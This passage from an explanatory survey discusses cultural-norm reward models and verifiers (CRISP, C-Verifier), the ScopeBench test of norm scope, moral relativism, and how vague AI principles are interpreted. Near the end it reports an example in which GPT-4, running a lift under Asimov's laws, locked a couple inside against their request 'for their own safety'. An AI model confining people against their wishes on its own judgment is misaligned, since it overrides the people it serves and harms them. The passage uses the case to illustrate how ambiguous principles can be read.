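To address this, the researchers trained reward models to write down criteria for a culturally good answer before judging. The training rewarded correct choices and criteria that made the correct choice more likely. In three of the languages, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another method reached 75.5% after training on comparable data, so most of the gain probably came from the data. But the new models' judgements depended more on content and less on surface features than before.

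### CRISP

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge whether an answer suits a culture. They began with 1,636 norms from existing collections, including NormAd, and had GPT-5.5 write situations in which a norm matters but isn't stated. Several models answered questions about what a person in the situation should do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm, rated each answer from 1 to 5.

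The reward model learned from pairs of answers to the same question. Training widens the gap between the rewards for the higher-rated and lower-rated answers, using the same formula that VALUEFLOW uses to rank texts. The reward model's input includes the culture, the situation and the question, but not the norm, so the model has to infer the norm. Its standard is therefore implicit, and users who disagree with it can't edit it.

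Yuan and colleagues first used the reward model to choose the best of 16 answers. They scored the chosen answers on a new test, NormCompass, and on an older one, *CultureForest*. Two *CultureForest* authors also worked on CRISP.

| Method of choosing | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| Best result of a general reward model | 3.83 | 56.2 |
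| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |

The NormCompass result is partly due to GPT-5.6 Sol rating both the training and test answers. Two people who rated 100 answers agreed with it about as well as with each other, but like the model, they could see the norm. CultureForest is a more independent test because a different model scores the answers. General reward models did no better there than random choice, while CRISP gained about 3 points.

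A further test used 71 situations. For each, GPT-5.6 Sol had written an appropriate answer, a vague one and one that broke the norm, all similar in tone and length. General reward models often preferred the appropriate answer to the vague one but were much less reliable at preferring it to the one that broke the norm. In one situation, someone in Germany receives a farewell present from colleagues, and the norm is to open it on receiving it. The general models preferred the answer that advised thanking everybody warmly and opening the present later in private, while CRISP preferred the answer that advised opening it in front of the group.

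Training other models with CRISP produced mixed results. Qwen3-4B's score on CultureForest rose from 56.2 to 57.6, or to 60.3 with an additional reward for explanations that used the relevant norm. Qwen3-8B's score stayed at 60.1, but fell to 58.8 with the additional reward, partly because the model produced more badly formatted answers. Training Qwen3-4B with a general reward model instead lowered its CultureForest score to 24.0 but raised its NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.52.

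### The verifier behind the CultureForest scores

Those scores come from C-Verifier, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters that the CultureForest researchers built. CRISP uses it only to score finished answers, not for training. C-Verifier takes an answer and a written norm, and classifies the answer as satisfying the norm, neutral to it or violating it. This is nearly the same task as labelling a text "conforms", "not applicable" or "conflicts", with the norm as the standard.

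Each question in CultureForest has three norms. An answer earns 1 point for satisfying a norm and loses 1 for violating it or 0.5 for being neutral, with half those values for norms that people may sometimes break. If hardly any answers violate a norm and a share s of them satisfy it, the final score is

score = 100 × (1.5s − 0.5)

The fall from 56.2 to 24.0 would then mean that the share of satisfied norms dropped from 71% to 49%. Training with the general reward model probably led Qwen3-4B to leave local norms unaddressed, but not necessarily to break them. That could also explain why NormCompass, which rates the proposed action as a whole, showed no such fall.

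C-Verifier was trained partly on constructed answers. In one example, a man greets his female cousin at a family gathering in Kabul. The norms are to use the right hand, avoid physical contact between men and women, and not wink at someone of the opposite sex. In one answer he offers his left hand, in another he touches her shoulder, and in a third he winks. In the fourth, he puts his right hand on his chest and smiles.

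Each of the first three answers is meant to violate one norm and satisfy the other two, so the correct label for the same text changes with the norm. A verifier that ignored the norm could be right on at most 9 of the 12 combinations, or 75%. C-Verifier was right about 91% of the time on constructed answers that it hadn't trained on, which is good evidence that it uses the norm. But the 91% also includes neutral cases, which the researchers made by pairing answers with unrelated norms, and a verifier could recognise many of those by topic alone.

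The researchers also tested C-Verifier on ordinary, human-labelled answers from seven language models. They trained it seven times, each time leaving out one model's answers and testing it on those.

| Judge | Constructed answers | Ordinary answers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| C-Verifier | 91–92% | 81–86% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 83% | 61–81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 85% | 61–82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, prompted | 78% | 56–85% |

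C-Verifier beat the prompted models on answers from six of the seven models, but Qwen3.5-Plus was slightly better on Gemini's answers. Part of C-Verifier's advantage may come from learning how these annotators distinguished "satisfies" from "neutral", which the prompted models had to infer from a short definition.

The annotators had to judge strictly by the written norm and not by their own knowledge. The validation therefore tests only whether the norm was applied correctly. It gives no evidence that the norm, which comes from the Cultural Atlas, describes people in Kabul well, or that they would agree with the verdicts.

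The evidence for C-Verifier is weakest on violations, the label that matters most to a filter. When C-Verifier rated the answers of 11 language models, it assigned violations an average probability of at most 1.5%. Either violations are that rare, in which case a verifier that never reported one would lose little accuracy on ordinary answers, or C-Verifier is missing them. The accuracy figures combine all three labels, so they don't show which is true. The constructed answers contain many violations, but a wink or an outstretched left hand is easier to spot than polite advice to open a present later.

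## Should every value be judged by local standards?

Values differ between cultures, so it may seem obvious that a classifier should judge each text by the values of the place it concerns. Written out, the argument has one premise and a conclusion:

1. People in different cultures hold different values.
2. Therefore, a classifier should judge each text by local values.

The premise describes what people believe, but the conclusion is about what a classifier ought to do. Rachels (1999), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, finds a similar gap in a popular argument for relativism. According to Herodotus, the ancient Greeks burned their dead fathers, the Callatians of India ate theirs, and each group was horrified by the other's custom. Their disagreement doesn't show that neither custom is objectively right or wrong. People have also disagreed about the shape of the earth, and some were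 mistaken.

The argument needs another premise, such as "The values people hold in a place are the right standard for judging what happens there." That is a moral claim, and even a perfect survey of the world's values couldn't establish it.

Some uses of local information don't assume that every value should be judged by local standards. Predicting a community's verdict requires knowing its values, good or bad, and applying even a universal value such as "Don't humiliate people" requires knowing local customs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks polygamy is right where it has good consequences and wrong where it has bad ones. That person isn't a relativist, because they apply one standard to different circumstances. Universalists can therefore agree that K, the cultural context, should be local, and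 their dispute with relativists is over whether V, the stated value, should be too.

### Three claims that people call relativism

| Position | Claim | What it would mean for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive relativism | Moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than the agreements | Nothing, without a further premise |
| Metaethical relativism | Moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices | A verdict that an act is right would have to specify a group |
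| Tolerance | People shouldn't interfere with actions based on moral views they reject, if reason can't settle the disagreement | A limit on what a platform does with a verdict |

Even descriptive relativism is controversial. Rachels argues that every lasting society must have certain rules. A group that didn't care for its infants would die out, and communication would break down if nobody expected others to tell the truth. But these rules are broad, and Rachels accepts that societies allow different exceptions to them. A classifier often has to judge the exceptions, such as whether praising a host's bad cooking conflicts with honesty, so agreement on the rule may not help it much.

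Only one version of metaethical relativism, agent relativism, supports judging every value by local standards. It holds that the relevant standards are those of the people whose conduct is in question. Appraiser relativism, which the encyclopedia describes as the more common position, instead uses the standards of whoever makes the judgement. On that view, a user in Oslo who checked a text about an office in Lagos would apply the user's own values.

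Agent relativists also have to say which group's standards apply to a person. According to the encyclopedia, someone's religious and national groups may hold opposite views on abortion, and there is no neutral way to divide the world into groups with moral authority. A group can also misapply its own moral code. Before the Civil War, some Americans argued against slavery from values that their society already held. If the standard is the group's basic principles, a classifier could be right to contradict most of the group's members, and a survey of their opinions would be the wrong source of reference labels.

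Tolerance doesn't follow from either form of relativism. We can't infer how to respond to moral disagreement from the fact that it exists. If all moral truths are relative, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. The philosopher David Wong once proposed adding the principle that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them. A society that values free speech might then be unable to justify interference to a society that restricts the press for the good of the community. But as the encyclopedia notes, this argument only works for people who already accept the principle.

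Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines normative relativism more strongly, as the view that it is wrong even to pass judgement on people who have adopted a different morality. Rachels separates judging from interfering, which is useful for classifiers because a platform can judge a post by labelling it without interfering by deleting it. For example, it could label a post as conflicting with equal treatment and still leave it online out of tolerance. A platform that automatically deletes posts with that label gives up this option.

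### The universalist reply

Universalists hold that some values apply to everyone, including people who reject them. Rachels defends this view by arguing that if a society's code determined what was right there, nobody could say that slavery in another society was wrong. Reformers could ask their own society to live up to its ideals, but they could not say that the ideals were mistaken.

Rachels also discusses Fauziya Kassindja, a 17-year-old who fled Togo and asked for asylum in the United States in 1996 to escape genital cutting. Rachels proposes judging the practice by whether it promotes or hinders the welfare of the people it affects. Defenders of the practice claim it benefits women and their families, so they too accept welfare as a relevant standard.

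The case also shows how unclear "local values" can be. Kassindja's father had opposed the practice and protected her four older sisters from it. After his death, his relatives had the authority to decide, and her mother and oldest sister helped her escape. A classifier that judged a report of these events by "the values of the community" would probably apply the relatives' values and leave out Kassindja's. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the related point that AI systems in general can reflect a majority's values while placing serious burdens on minorities. It therefore calls for a procedure that separates legitimate differences in values from preventable harm.

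Relativists can reply that universalists assume what needs proving, because relativists dispute that any practice is wrong everywhere. They can also point out that people disagree about what welfare is. A universalist might answer that we have better reason to believe that slavery is wrong than to believe any argument for relativism.

Several philosophers take positions in between. According to the encyclopedia, Wong argues in his later work that more than one morality can be true, but that every true morality must promote cooperation and allow individuals to flourish. True moralities may share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently. A classifier built on this view would apply a few values everywhere and let the weights of the others vary. Its developer would still need to decide which values apply everywhere.

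### Conforming to a value and being right

A text can conform to a terrible value. Rachels imagines a South African in 1975 who wonders whether apartheid is morally correct and, as a relativist, only has to check whether it fits society's code. Suppose a classifier receives the sentence "The guard sent the black family away from the whites-only beach." The correct verdict is "conforms" under the value "Keep the races separate" and "conflicts" under "Treat people equally". Both verdicts correctly describe how the guard's act relates to a standard, but whether the guard acted rightly depends on which standard is justified, which the classifier hasn't assessed.

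Users may still take "conforms" to mean "right". In experiments that the encyclopedia summarises, researchers asked participants whether two people who disagreed about a moral question could both be correct. Participants more often said that only one could be correct when the two people shared a culture. They also said this more often about some issues, such as robbery, than others, such as abortion, and more often when they held strong beliefs about the issue or thought most people agreed on it. The experiments didn't involve classifiers, but they suggest that users are most likely to mistake conformity for rightness when a text comes from their own culture and the value seems obvious to them.

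A label's name can make conformity to one value look like general approval. Bang and colleagues' model may label a text "non-sexist" when judging it against the value that some roles suit women better. Bang and colleagues explain that they included such values to represent existing views and that they don't endorse sexism. But a moderator who saw only the label would reasonably think the model had found the text free of sexism. The label "Conforms to 'some roles suit women better'" would be much harder to misread. Delphi's website could not have displayed a label like this because Delphi had no stated standard.

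### ScopeBench

If some values apply everywhere and others only locally, a classifier needs to identify a norm's scope, meaning the set of people it binds. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 language models could do this. Of its 3,323 norms, 2,348 are local norms from 49 countries, such as not sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which the researchers attribute to China. They count the other 975 as universal, such as the ban on torture.

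They first asked each model whether a norm was universal or specific to a culture. They then named four countries one at a time, including the home country if the norm was local, and asked whether the norm was specifically tied to that country's culture. Finally, they asked the models whether statements were accurate. GPT-5.5 had written these statements to contain a mistake about scope, such as presenting a universal norm as a local custom. The table shows percentage error rates for five of the models.

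| Model | Called a universal norm local | Called a local norm universal | Tied a local norm to a wrong country | Missed its home country | Failed on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 10.1 | 55.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 52.2 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.2 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.9 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 64.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5 | 3.1 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 41.8 |

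When the models chose between "universal" and "specific", they labeled up to 70% of the universal norms as specific, but no model labeled more than 8% of the local norms as universal. When they judged one country at a time, they linked up to 33% of the local norms to a wrong country but hardly ever linked a universal norm to any country.

Part of this reversal comes from the questions. For a universal norm, the right answer about every country is "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" will rarely be wrong. GPT-4.1's error rate on universal norms fell from 70% to 0.2%, but denying that the torture ban belongs specifically to Peru doesn't show that a model considers it universal. Llama 4 Maverick answered "yes" more readily, so it recognised more home countries but also accepted more wrong ones. The two formats also define overgeneralising differently. Tying a Chinese norm to one more country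 is a much smaller mistake than calling it universal, and it may not be a mistake. People in Japan also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, but a model that said so would lose the point if Japan was among the options.

Shared norms probably don't explain the whole 33%, because two human annotators made this kind of error on only 8% of a sample. But the annotators may not have known which neighbouring countries shared a custom, in which case they would have answered "no" and been marked correct.

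The first question is also ambiguously worded. Liang and colleagues define a universal norm as one with "cross-cultural binding force", which is a claim about what people ought to do. Their prompt describes it as a norm that "applies broadly across most human societies", which could also mean that most societies follow it in practice. Some of the universal norms come from the UN convention on discrimination against women. A model could classify equal treatment as binding on everyone and still answer that it doesn't apply broadly, because many societies don't practise it. This ambiguity may explain some of the high error rates, although several models given the same prompt made almost no such errors.

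### Are the norms too easy to sort?

Liang and colleagues took the universal norms from human-rights treaties, medical ethics standards, theories of values and test sets for AI safety and ethics, but took many of the local ones from a survey about behaviour that might be unfamiliar to outsiders. As a result, 89% of the local norms are in the categories of custom, religion or etiquette, and none of the universal norms are. Labelling everything in those three categories local and everything else universal would be right 92% of the time. The models were given only the text of each norm, but the wording often indicated its category. GPT-5.4's score of 93.3% is therefore weak evidence that it based its answers on whom each norm applies to. Labelling every norm local would score 71%, not far below GPT-4.1's 77%.

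Three annotators each agreed or disagreed with the label that a norm had received from its source, and the norm stayed in the collection if at least two agreed. This removed 1,022 of the 4,345 candidates. Liang and colleagues describe the removed norms as ambiguous, but at least two annotators had disagreed with the label of each. Removing these norms preserved the link between source and answer, which reversing their labels would have weakened.

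The removed norms often concerned hospitality, respect for family and religious rules about food, where a widely shared value takes a local form. Value classifiers have to deal with many such cases. The norm against public criticism, for example, is a local form of "avoid giving offence", a value that people in most places would recognise. Liang and colleagues consider the removal an advantage because a test with two labels needs clear answers. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how models would handle the mixed cases.

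The annotators had seen the proposed labels, which may have influenced them. Two other people labelled 100 of the remaining norms without seeing those labels. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78, and their final answers matched the reference labels 94% of the time. The reference labels are therefore fairly dependable for the norms that stayed in the collection.

### Knowing the scope and still accepting the mistake

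Six of the 21 models sorted at least 97% of the norms correctly but failed on 40% to 42% of the false statements, either accepting them or adding more wrong information. Across all 21 models, accuracy at sorting norms barely correlated with performance on the statements (0.09).

Failure rates varied widely with the type of mistake. Models failed on 2% to 17% of the statements that presented a local norm as universal, 41% to 71% of those that attributed a local norm to a neighbouring country, and 44% to 87% of those that presented a universal norm as local. Recognising that a norm has been attributed to the wrong country requires knowledge that the sorting test didn't measure, so a low correlation is less surprising than it first appears.

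Some of the statements may also be true. GPT-5.5 was told to present a universal norm as if it came from one culture or was unique to it. The invented example "In Swedish culture, nobody may torture a prisoner" is true of Sweden, and a reader could accept it without believing that other countries allow torture. Other statements may attribute a norm to a neighbouring culture that shares it. Liang and colleagues checked the scoring with human annotators and with models from two other companies, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the scorers' instructions already described each statement as inaccurate, so their agreement doesn't show that the statements were inaccurate.

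Someone who uses a classifier can specify whom a value applies to by adding a sentence to it, such as "This applies to all staff, whatever the custom in their country." Whoever writes that sentence then decides the value's scope, so the classifier doesn't have to infer it.

### Should engineers only apply the values?

Bang and colleagues propose that society should define the values and that engineers' role should be limited to building systems that apply them. An advantage over an ordinary filter is that people outside the company can read a stated value, object to it and ask for a change. Bang and colleagues wrote the values for their experiment themselves, so they didn't test how this division of work would function.

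An experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project came closer to testing it. About 1,000 adults in the United States proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports that some proposals contradicted each other. One asked for acceptance of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another opposed training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered the proposals and rewrote the successful ones as training instructions, so their choices also affected what the public's values would mean in practice.

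Vague values leave even more of these choices to the model. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. A couple who didn't know about a deadly epidemic asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. The law's wording allows this decision, but it also allows the opposite one, since locking people up harms them.

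He et al. measured the problem with 56 principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written rules for the model's behaviour. Five other language models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations followed each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a principle about recognising everyone's right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85% of them.

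The figures probably overstate the disagreement about what the principles mean. The original principles were instructions for choosing the better of two answers, and He and colleagues rewrote them as requirements for a single answer. A pasta recipe neither recognises nor denies a right to equality, so the models may have disagreed about whether the principle applied. A value classifier has the same difficulty whenever it chooses between "conflicts" and "not applicable".

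### Definitions, precedents and appeals

Courts also work with vague laws, and they have ways to limit the disagreement. Agencies write detailed regulations, judges follow earlier decisions, and higher courts can correct lower ones. He and colleagues tried two similar methods with language models: rewriting a principle to make it clearer, and telling all the models to interpret it in the same way, for example narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy:

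D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of models that give the answer y. D is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

Both methods reduced the average disagreement. On the five most disputed principles, the models disagreed the most, or close to it, when they had no instructions about interpretation. Many different instructions reduced disagreement over a principle about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a principle about wanting solely to benefit humanity.

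For a value classifier, the policies and libraries of precedents described earlier do part of this, and appeals could do more. If the woman who criticised her colleague's plan challenged the verdict "conflicts", a panel of staff could decide the case and add it to the precedents. The classifier could then use guidance from people who know the office to judge similar remarks.

These methods make the objection less serious but don't remove it. Five models can agree on a bad interpretation, so consistency isn't evidence that they understood the value as its authors meant it. Choosing between a narrow and a broad interpretation is partly a choice of values, especially for contested concepts such as social justice. If engineers write the definitions and settle the appeals, they still decide what society's values mean. Bang and colleagues' proposal therefore works only if the people who choose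 a value also have a say in how it applies to difficult cases.

### Fair ways to choose

People in a society hold different values, so the proposal also needs a method for choosing among them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose principles, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Reasonable people would continue to disagree about that theory, so using it would impose some people's values on others.

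Gabriel doesn't think that each society should simply decide for itself. Governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI for oppression, even with wide public support. Societies with decent but different principles can also come into conflict, and the same AI system may operate in many countries. Gabriel considers three other approaches.

One approach is to look for principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate, since they can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most questions open. They would rule out a value that permits torture, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether to criticise a colleague in public. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

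Another approach is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. In the office example, they wouldn't know whether they would be the critic, the colleague with the faulty plan or a newcomer from a culture where public criticism is a disgrace. They would probably want a right of appeal. But this is a thought experiment, and people may disagree about what someone behind the veil would choose.

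The third approach is to combine people's actual views, either by calculation or by discussion and voting. Mathematical problems can make this difficult. Suppose three departments of equal size each rank three values for the company's classifier.

| Department | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Candour | Courtesy | Loyalty |
| Sales | Courtesy | Loyalty | Candour |
| Support | Loyalty | Candour | Courtesy |

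Two of the three departments prefer candour to courtesy, two prefer courtesy to loyalty, and two prefer loyalty to candour. Whichever value the company ranks first, two departments would prefer a different one. Gabriel cites a series of similar results showing that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet every mild condition of reasonableness. A vote can still produce a decision that people accept, but that decision will depend partly on the voting rule.

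People may also only appear to agree on a value. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but interpreted them in substantially different ways. People may all vote for "fairness" because each has a different idea of it. Gabriel therefore wants principles that offer concrete guidance and that people still support after seeing them in practice. Before adopting a value, a company could test this by showing staff the verdicts it produces on a few dozen real messages and asking whether they still want it.
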